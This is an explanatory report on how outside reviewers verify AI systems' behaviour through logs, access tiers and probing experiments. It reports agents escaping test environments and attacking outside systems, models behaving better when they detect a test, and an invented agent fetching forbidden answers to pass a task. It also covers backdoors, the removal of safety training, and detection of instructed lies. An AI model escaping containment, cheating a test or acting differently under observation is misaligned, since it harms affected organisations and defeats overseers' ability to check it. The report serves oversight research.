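# What outside reviewers of AI systems can verify from curated packages and from raw logs

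## What an outside reviewer receives, and who prepares it

An outside review of an AI system is an examination by people who do not work for the company that built it (the developer). The developer trains the model, runs it and keeps the records. The reviewer spends days or months testing the model, reading some of the records and perhaps talking to staff, then publishes a report. Reviewers are also called auditors, evaluators or assessors, and they range from small nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, in Berkeley) to the consulting firm Accenture.

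Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification from evaluation in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit, as they use the term, does both and relies on deep access to non-public information. They add that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer does give reviewers access to its files, it is usually under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees.

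Those terms became a public question in 2026, when developers began to disclose that their AI agents had done things nobody had authorised. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed that the model had got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into outside organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By November, California had sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

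Records matter more in such cases than they would with slower machines. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents act so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on other AI systems to monitor them (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026). If no person was watching, the log is most of the remaining evidence, and it is stored on the developer's servers.

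### One event, as a row and as a sentence

Take an invented case. One night in March an agent has the job of repairing a sorting program inside a closed test environment. Its repairs keep failing, so it fetches a file of answers from an outside file host, which the rules of the test forbid. The system writes this row:

| Time (UTC) | Run | Agent | Task | Tool | Input | Output | Network rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
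| 4 March, 02:17:41 | 0412 | A17 | repair sorting program | command line | fetch answers.csv from outside host | success; 48,213 bytes | no outside hosts |

Weeks later, the developer sends a reviewer an account of the month's testing that describes the same event in one sentence: "During a coding evaluation, an agent attempted to contact an external file host."

The sentence is true, but a reviewer who has only that sentence cannot tell that the transfer succeeded, what the file was, that a rule forbade the transfer, or whether A17 had tried the same thing ten minutes earlier.

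A raw log is the record as the system wrote it, before anyone selected, summarised or redacted any of it. A variable-level log (a descriptive phrase, not an official standard) keeps every field of every event separately, like the row above, so that a reader can recompute any summary. For example, a reader could check the developer's total by filtering for successful transfers and grouping them by agent. Some raw logs are not variable-level because the system writes them as running text that is hard to count, and a variable-level log may not be raw because somebody filtered out rows before sending it.

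A transcript is the record of one AI run, with its inputs, outputs and tool calls. The row above would be one step among perhaps thousands in A17's transcript. Some transcripts also include the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Just before 02:17, the chain of thought might contain a line like "the expected results may be on a public host". In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

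Even raw logs are reliable only to the extent that the developer has kept them intact. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing agents, gives evidence a higher grade when less tampering could go unnoticed. An agent's own account of what it did gets a 0, a provider's unsigned logs get a 1, and records that pass every check in the protocol get a 3.

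Reviewers often receive a review package, a set of documents, summaries and selected records that the developer prepares. Its contents vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single document, Anthropic's internal version of the report under review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came sixteen days later and covered another part of the same report. For that review, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data.

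*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk systems, specifies the contents of what it calls an audit package. The package includes the policy version, a description of the deployment, a manifest of the evidence, test results and scores, and the final decision, with a cryptographic hash of each component. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Hashes let a third party check integrity, meaning that nobody has altered a record since it was hashed, but they can't show whether a record was left out of the package. The proposal therefore overstates their value when it claims that they end the need to trust the vendor.

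### Who decides at each step

The agent chose to fetch the answer file, but the developer's engineers had set the limits on what it could do when they gave it a command line and a network connection. They had also decided which fields the system records and how long it keeps them. If they had left out the output column to save storage, the developer could not have given that data to reviewers later, even if it wanted to.

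The developer then agrees on a scope with the reviewer (the dates, systems and questions), and its staff search the logs for material within that scope, using a criterion called the selection rule. A search for connections that the firewall blocked, for example, would miss the answer file, because the firewall let it through. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI set the dates for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and assembled the first batch of transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion.

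After selection, the developer's legal or security staff sanitise the material by removing or altering whatever they consider sensitive. In the invented case, they mask the file host's name, replace the model's name with "a research model", and reduce the chain of thought to a paraphrase.

The reviewer comes in only at this point, and decides what to open first, what to doubt and what else to ask for. Reviewers can obtain more by asking, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report. Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions, and METR then obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. How much a reviewer can open also depends on time. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before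 its release, while a voluntary standard among evaluators describes twenty or more as often necessary.

The reviewer writes the report, but the developer usually reads it before publication, and the developer's rights at that point vary by contract. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing. In the later review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to state whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. This lets readers give less weight to findings that depend on evidence they cannot see.

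### Four kinds of claim

Reviewers use these records to support four kinds of claims: that something happened, how often it happened, that it did not happen, and why it happened. A package with ample evidence for one kind of claim may be nearly useless for another.

One authentic row is enough to establish that something happened. If the row above is genuine, agent A17 fetched the answers. The developer picked the row, but that does little harm here, because a company has no obvious motive to invent evidence against itself, and nothing it left out could change the fact that A17 fetched them.

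How often a behavior occurs is harder to verify, because a rate needs a denominator. Suppose the developer searches for the name of the file host and hands over the 300 transcripts that match, and 12 of them contain a successful download. The reviewer can report that 4 percent of the search results contain one. If the developer ran 40,000 agents that month and the search caught every download, the rate among all agents was 0.03 percent. If some agents successfully downloaded from other hosts, the rate was higher, but nobody can work out from the package by how much.

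Claims that something did not happen place the greatest demands on the records. The reviewer needs records from every place where the event could have occurred, some assurance that they are intact, and a method that would have detected the event. Random sampling helps, up to a calculable limit. Suppose the reviewer draws 300 of the 40,000 runs at random and finds no downloads. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean draws would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 percent, so a rate much above 1 percent is unlikely. But a 1 percent rate would still mean downloads in 400 runs. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would recognise a download. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* therefore asks auditors who have measured their own detection to publish their false alarm rate alongside their catch rate, because a tool could catch every event simply by flagging everything.

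A reviewer may also want to know why an agent acted as it did. A line in A17's chain of thought about looking for the expected results is evidence of how it reasoned, but the same line would fit an agent that had misread the rules or one that training had rewarded for taking shortcuts. To tell these apart, a reviewer would want the training records and access to the model, to run the task again with one condition changed. Wijk and colleagues had raw chains of thought from the Hugging Face attack but could not query the main model involved, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside their scope.

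### Why developers hold back, and why reviewers ask for more

The most familiar reason for limiting access is to protect trade secrets. People who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said developers worry that an evaluator who has worked inside one company will take what they learned to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once.

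In November METR published a report on how quickly AI development is accelerating inside Anthropic, based partly on benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Anthropic redacted a lot of the report, and Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, gave a better reason for this than commercial self-interest. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that an exact account of what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

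The security argument is similar. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and that a full description of a safeguard can help people who want to break it. Logs from products in public use also raise a privacy problem because they contain users' conversations, including medical questions, business plans and the names of third parties. Those users did not agree to let a stranger read their conversations, and deleting names does not always hide who the users are.

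Access also takes staff time, especially after an incident, when the engineers who can explain the logs are busy repairing the damage. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during what they described as an unusually busy period. Only developers that let reviewers in take on these burdens, so a voluntary system may put the more responsible companies at a disadvantage.

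The reviewers' argument begins with the developer's stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They also point out that public documents rarely give a test's exact conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. A package the same company prepares can have the same gaps. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI contrast outside reviewers' position with that of government investigators after a plane crash, who can compel evidence and preserve records. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes them at length on this point.

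Reviewers also cannot request a record they do not know exists, which is the practical reason to talk to staff and read internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She was objecting to the terms OpenAI had given four outside assessors in November. None of them can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

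Much of the developers' case is against publishing material, and applies less to letting a reviewer read it on the premises. A rival learns nothing from a log that one person reads under a confidentiality agreement, unless that person talks or changes jobs. Companies already show secrets on controlled terms to financial auditors, potential buyers, and penetration testers, who try to break into a system on its owner's behalf. Anthropic's dealings with METR over the November report went roughly this way, with wide access first and heavy redaction afterwards. Outsiders must therefore trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement but leaves them unable to check the evidence themselves. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that trade secrets can be the very evidence a judgement of risk depends on, so some of these redactions will fall on the parts that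 matter most. Even under a confidentiality agreement, the reading itself raises concerns about users' privacy and takes staff time.

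## Levels of access to a model and to its developer's records

In the early 2020s, as far as the public knew, outside reviewers of the leading models could do little more than type inputs and read outputs. The argument that this is too little goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access from software testing, and added outside-the-box access for other material the developer holds related to the model. Each term names an access tier, which defines what a reviewer may query, inspect or change. Later papers reused some or all of these terms but assigned different kinds of access to them, so two reviewers who both report grey-box access may have been able to do quite different things.

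### Black-box access

A reviewer with black-box access chooses inputs, sends them to the model and reads the outputs. They can run standard test questions, write attacks by hand, or try prompts that have already worked on other models. In the invented case of A17, the agent that fetched a forbidden answer file, the reviewer could give the same model the same sorting task 300 times and count how often it contacts an outside host.

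A single fetch in those trials proves that the model can do it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access partly on this ground. An output is evidence about the system itself, and they consider evidence from other forms of access less conclusive. A black-box test also costs less and can stay the same when the developer changes how it trains the model. Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for any audit and accept that it has blind spots. For example, queries can't show what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

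The trials also give a rate, but only for the inputs the reviewer picked. Six fetches in 300 trials would mean a rate of about 2 percent for that task and wording, but the rate across the developer's 40,000 runs that month could be very different.

Claims that a model lacks a certain behaviour are the hardest to verify by querying it. A model can receive more inputs than anyone could try, and Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about the rest without further assumptions. The reviewer has to guess which inputs matter, which works poorly for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organisation, describes a newer problem, which is that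 some models can tell a test from real use and may behave better during the test.

To find out why a model does something, the reviewer can change one thing at a time, such as deleting the rule against outside hosts, and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also ask the model for its reasons, but Casper and colleagues note that these explanations tend not to match how the model reached its answer.

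### Grey-box access

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a score for every possible next token. Reviewers may see these scores, called logits, or the probabilities computed from them, usually as logarithms (log-probabilities). Some reviewers also get a limited set of activations, the numbers that the model's units produce as it processes an input.

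Probabilities mainly help with claims about how often something happens. Suppose that at 02:17 A17's model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing the command that fetched the file. A reviewer who sees only outputs and replays that step 300 times has about a 26 percent chance of seeing the command (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), and needs roughly 3,000 replays for a 95 percent chance. A reviewer who sees the probabilities can calculate the command's chance from one pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore expect log-probabilities to give firmer results from fewer samples. However, this calculation covers only that command at that point in the run. An agent can fetch a file with many different commands after many lines of reasoning, so estimating the total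 chance that it fetches the file still takes sampling.

### White-box access

A reviewer with white-box access can see everything inside the model, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the activations, and the gradients, which measure how much a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. An algorithm can use the gradients to find which change to a prompt pushes the model closest to a forbidden behaviour, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no person would think to try. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on an openly available model and then also worked on the closed ones. Reviewers can also alter the activations directly, which sometimes exposes failures that are hard to trigger through text.

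Access to a model's internals supports a claim that the model does not do something better than any other form of model access. Casper and colleagues describe a reviewer who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A reviewer who can only query the chatbot can do no more than collect answers that look even-handed. If the reviewer can also see the model's activations, they can train a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user said they were conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than even-handed answers, although the model might hold the information in a form that the classifier misses. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is still an unsolved problem.

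They also class fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on new examples, as a white-box technique. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training. If brief fine-tuning brings out detailed advice on weapons, the model probably had the knowledge already. That matters if someone steals the weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning to customers.

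Seeing a model's weights doesn't always help a reviewer. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tested an AI auditor on small networks that make clinical predictions. With a calculator, the auditor did as well from the predictions alone as with the weights. The largest network had 38,401 weights, so the result is only weak evidence about frontier models. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which drew on interviews with AI researchers, also found that the access people need varies greatly with their question.

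For what happened on 4 March, the weights are useless, because they would be the same whether or not A17 had fetched the file.

### Outside-the-box access

Outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test findings. Casper and colleagues argue that this material helps reviewers design better tests, spot likely problems and trace failures to their source. They cite audits of widely used training datasets that turned up hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. A reviewer who knows that a developer trained its model on ratings from an unrepresentative group can look for biases the group might have passed on.

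Brundage and colleagues put logs in this tier too. Their list of access types also includes records of computing use, board minutes, emails approving a release, and interviews with staff. A reviewer can use logs to establish that A17 fetched the file and, if they have all the logs, how many other agents did the same in March. Training records can help explain why the agents did it.

A claim that no agent fetched anything else is harder to support, even with every log. To check that a system logs every external action, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires a reviewer to match the log, in both directions, against an independent record that every relevant action has to reach. For A17, that might be a network gateway's record. A transfer that appears in the gateway's record but not in the agent log shows that the log is incomplete. Even a perfect match cannot rule out an action that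 bypassed both.

### The model without the records, and the records without the model

A reviewer can have extensive access to a model and none to its developer's records, or the reverse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, has white-box access but no logs of what the developer's own copies did. They could show that the model can break a network rule, and perhaps find out what inside it makes that likely, but not whether any agent ever broke one. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had full transcripts of what the agents had done but no right to query the main model.

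Greater access to either the model or the developer's records rarely makes up for a lack of access to the other. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor is very hard to find by querying the model, even for a reviewer who has the full training dataset. A reviewer who has both the model and the records still has to check that they match, because the developer may have changed the model after recording the logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviewers compare statistical signatures of the model they tested and the model in public use.

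### Two schemes from January 2026

Two papers published in January 2026 turned these ideas into numbered levels. Charnock and colleagues cover outside tests of a model's dangerous capabilities before release. They separately grade how much access to the model, information about it and time evaluators get, then combine the grades into Access Levels 1 to 3 (AL1 to AL3). They relate these levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access. The code recognises three standards for this, and they match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. They acknowledge that this matching is their own interpretation.

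Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which grade how confident a reviewer can be in an audit's conclusions. The audits cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. In both schemes, each level adds to the access given at the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Records, documents and staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, a version without safety training, filters on or off | Minimal: system prompt, the model's tools and permissions, outline of training topics, assertions about internal tests, list of safeguards with performance figures | At least 20 business days |
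| AL2 | Grey-box: adds log-probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses, fine-tuning on the reviewer's data | Substantial: adds tool configurations, run-time settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: adds all activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards a custom objective, full access to filters | Comprehensive: adds breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |
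| AAL-1, limited assurance | Black-box queries to several versions, with chain of thought and logits; filters on or off | Overview of safeguards, some non-public information on the system, organisation chart, written statements by the company | A few weeks to a small number of months |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable | Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, safety documents, decision records, part of the training data, past incidents, staff interviews | Months at least |
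| AAL-3, high assurance | White-box access to all models | Training data, detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, internal messages on safety, any system, process or decision | Several years |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Weights and deployment configurations open to inspection | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, several independent teams with full access to the organisation, short-notice inspections | Continuous |

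AL3 is far narrower than AAL-3. A reviewer at AL3 can read every activation in one model but has no record of what that model did after release. Charnock and colleagues include transcripts of the developer's internal tests, but no deployment logs. They didn't design their scheme for investigating incidents like A17's, and it would be little use for that.

The assurance levels are more explicit about what a reviewer would miss. Brundage and colleagues write that reviewers at AAL-1 take the company's statements largely at face value and can't detect undisclosed systems or any deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, reviewers can catch a company that reports only its favourable test results, but they have to assume that the areas they sampled are representative, so they would miss A17's run if it fell outside the sample. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, including large training runs the company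 failed to mention. Only AAL-4 is meant for a company that is actively trying to deceive its reviewers. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

The papers also disagree about which tier some kinds of access belong to:

| What the reviewer gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
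| Chain of thought | Not classified | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data | White-box | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
| Version without safety training | Not classified | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | Separate scale for information | Outside-the-box |
| System logs | Not classified | Not classified | Outside-the-box |

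Access labels can be inconsistent even within one paper. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as black-box access but include chain of thought and logits, which they classify as grey-box in their glossary. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found in 2026 that there is no agreed vocabulary for access to frontier models, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A review is therefore much more informative if it lists what the reviewers could query, read and change than if it only names a tier.

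### Time, computing power and versions without safeguards

Being allowed to query a model or read extra documents helps reviewers little if they don't have time to do it. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues add that reviewers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. During a longer review, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one being tested.

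Rate limits, which cap how many queries a reviewer may send in a given period, can use up the time that remains. Suppose each run of the sorting task takes two hours and the developer allows ten runs at once. The 3,000 runs that would probably reveal a one-in-a-thousand behaviour then take 25 days of continuous running, nearly all of a four-week review. Brundage and colleagues complain of "crushingly low rate limits". They also describe providers that, when their servers are overloaded, switch to a weaker model without telling anyone, which gives reviewers results for a model they didn't mean to test.

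A reviewer also needs enough computing power to use deep access fully, and somebody has to pay for that computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats data and computing power as resources separate from access, and suggests that more of either may make an important audit possible when a company refuses deeper access to its model.

Reviewers who want to know the worst a model could do also need a version without safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the reviewer can't tell whether it could. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Results from such a version don't describe what customers get, so Brundage and colleagues list access to the production version, with all its safeguards on, separately.

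### Leaks, and the few firms that could qualify

Deeper access gives a reviewer more to leak. Charnock and colleagues explain that a reviewer who sees log-probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's architecture, and that one who stress-tests filters ends up with a list of ways around them. A malicious reviewer could use a helpful-only version of the model to help with a cyberattack. According to Compare the Cloud's summary, the RUSI report concludes that evaluators' access is itself a serious security problem.

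Casper and colleagues reply that reviewers don't need a copy of the model. Reviewers can send their analyses to the developer's servers and get back only the results, which the paper calls de facto white-box access, or they can work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues also cite the legal rules on conflicts of interest that bind financial auditors, and add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than outside reviewers, because rivals regularly try to hire them. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards are good enough for companies to offer AL2 now.

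These replies are convincing about theft of the weights but weaker about disclosure of what a reviewer remembers. A server can block the download of a file, but only a contract and a professional reputation keep a reviewer from describing a filter's weak point to others. Casper and colleagues themselves doubt that, without outside legal structures, companies could hold visiting reviewers to the rules as firmly as their own staff. They also say that designing a system that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem.

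Only a few firms may be able to meet the conditions. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They also want accredited reviewers for AAL-2 and above. Evaluation is already concentrated in well-resourced places, according to the field surveys that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews. Developers also choose whom to admit, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) warns that this lets them favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less.

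Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, partly so that one firm's mistake doesn't go unnoticed. They propose that a lead auditor hire specialists for parts of the work, which would let small groups contribute without running a whole audit. They are encouraged by product safety, where demand for testing eventually produced enough qualified laboratories, but they also report that a handful of large organisations still dominate that industry despite a steady supply of specialist start-ups.

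Some concentration of the deepest access among a few reviewers is probably unavoidable, but developers can still give others shallower access. Black-box access with generous rate limits is cheap enough to offer to many independent groups, including academics who could not afford an AAL-2 audit. These groups could not determine what happened inside the company, but any of them might find a failure that the accredited firm missed.

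## Experiments that measure what more access adds

The arguments for deeper access are mostly about what a reviewer could do with it in principle. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho measured the benefit by giving simulated reviewers different amounts of access and scoring the results. Other researchers have run auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team, or an AI agent, tries to find it without knowing what it is. The two kinds of experiment give different results on how much looking inside the model helps, largely because their reviewers start with different things.

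### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho vary the reviewer's access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the reviewer sees only the model's output. The next level adds the score behind that output (a logit or log-probabilities). Further levels add the hidden layers, which are the stages of computation between input and output, one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts the reviewer has. Compute is the number of parameters (weights) in the probe, a small neural network that stands in for the reviewer.

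For each combination of the three, they train a probe on examples with known correct answers and test it on new ones. They repeat this 64 times with different random draws, tuning the probe's settings each time so that a low score reflects scarce resources more than poor tuning.

A level curve joins the combinations of access and queries that score equally well, like a contour line on a map. Suppose that 1,000 queries with outputs only and 100 queries with one hidden layer both score 0.90. These points lie on the same curve, so a reviewer who is refused the hidden layer can make up for it with ten times as many queries. If the outputs-only reviewer stays below 0.90 however many queries they make, extra queries cannot replace the hidden layer at that score. Where the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access does not change the score.

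A reviewer can't draw these curves during a review, because that requires full access to the model and knowledge of the right answers. They would have to use curves from models that researchers had already studied and hope that the new model behaves similarly.

### Fairness gaps

One task is to estimate how differently a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, treats two groups. If a lending model approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, its fairness gap is 0.15. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with only five numbers in each input. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers for a large gap and penalised others for one. The probe estimated the gap from between 4 and 100 queries, split evenly between the two groups. They scored the probe by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and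 the true value.

For probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access adds so little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. A reviewer who sees the outputs already has the right kind of information and mainly needs more of it. Seeing the hidden layers doesn't change which applicants are in the sample. If the reviewer subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's, using n queries split evenly between the two groups, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is at most 1/√n, which is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100.

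Extra computing power probably matters less in real audits, since a reviewer can subtract two averages in a spreadsheet with almost no computation. The probe has to learn to do this from a list of numbers that grows with the number of queries, reaching 5,450 for 100 queries. The smallest probes had so few parameters to spare that their layers shrank to a single unit.

### Answers to a different question

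A developer that wants its model to look better could answer a reviewer's query with the model's response to a different input. Suppose a reviewer asks about an applicant whom a lending model rejects. The developer could run the model on a similar applicant whom the model accepts, and report "accepted".

To test whether a reviewer could catch this, Goyal, Cen and Ho trained another 1,500 small classifiers and gave the probe equal numbers of honest and substituted responses. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen substituted response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

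When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average across the amounts of data and compute, the hidden layer nearest the output added a further 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

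The prediction alone is useless here because every "accepted" looks the same. A reviewer could tell that this applicant should have been rejected only if they already knew how the model decides, and the probe was tested on models it had not seen in training. Internal values contain traces of the input that produced them, so they can show that it differs from the input the reviewer sent. The layer nearest the input probably keeps traces that later layers lose.

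These scores also depend on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant run for comparison, the developer substituted the nearest input with the opposite answer. Such inputs tend to lie close to the model's boundary between yes and no, so their logits were near zero, and a probe with the logit caught them almost perfectly. In the main experiment, the developer picked substitutes that the model answered as confidently as the original, but still passed on the real internal values from the substituted run. A developer who also invented those values might evade detection better, although inventing consistent values across several layers is harder than changing one word.

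"Fairwashing" is researchers' term for making a system look fairer than it is. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) reviews work on several forms of it and on the theoretical limits of detecting them. Fairness measures are particularly vulnerable because they depend on the sample tested, so a developer who controls the sample can influence the result. Developers may also have a motive to do so. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that fixing unfairness often makes a model perform worse for the groups it had favoured, which can discourage companies from fixing it. Cryptographic methods could check that a company's answers are faithful, but these methods need the company's cooperation and have not yet been adopted.

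The score of 0.50 slightly understates what a reviewer with only black-box access can do when the model is also on public sale. The reviewer can buy access as an ordinary customer, send some of the same queries, and compare the answers. That doesn't work for a model the developer uses only internally.

### Lies

For lie detection, Goyal, Cen and Ho used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true. A system prompt, placed before the conversation, instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The dataset includes only statements that the model gets right under neutral prompts, so a wrong answer after an instruction to deceive counts as a lie. For example, when told to deceive, Llama described Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a kind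 of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probe. "No hidden layers" means the text of the reply and a summary of its log-probabilities, and "one hidden layer" adds the layer nearest the output.

| Model | 100 transcripts, no hidden layers | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
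|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, access to a single hidden layer helped slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts. Each further layer added at most 0.01, partly because a probe given one layer and plenty of data was already close to perfect. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes.

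Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with a hidden layer scored far better than 3,000 without one. For Gemma the two scored almost the same, and for Mistral the extra transcripts helped more. Mistral's layer nearest the output seems to hold less of the useful information, since its scores kept rising as the probe received deeper layers. A regulator who based an access requirement on Qwen would set the wrong one for Mistral.

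The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies not included in their training. These included denying knowledge to a user who had announced a harmful purpose, deliberately choosing the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and claiming the opposite of the model's usual description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar type to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the scores for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. For probes with hidden layers, more training transcripts usually made the results on new types slightly worse.

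Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. They withheld the system prompt from the probe, but the model had processed that prompt before replying, so its hidden layers could still contain traces of it. The drop for Llama was smallest on lies about self-description, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. If they are right, part of the hidden layer's advantage comes from information that a reviewer could have read in the complete transcript.

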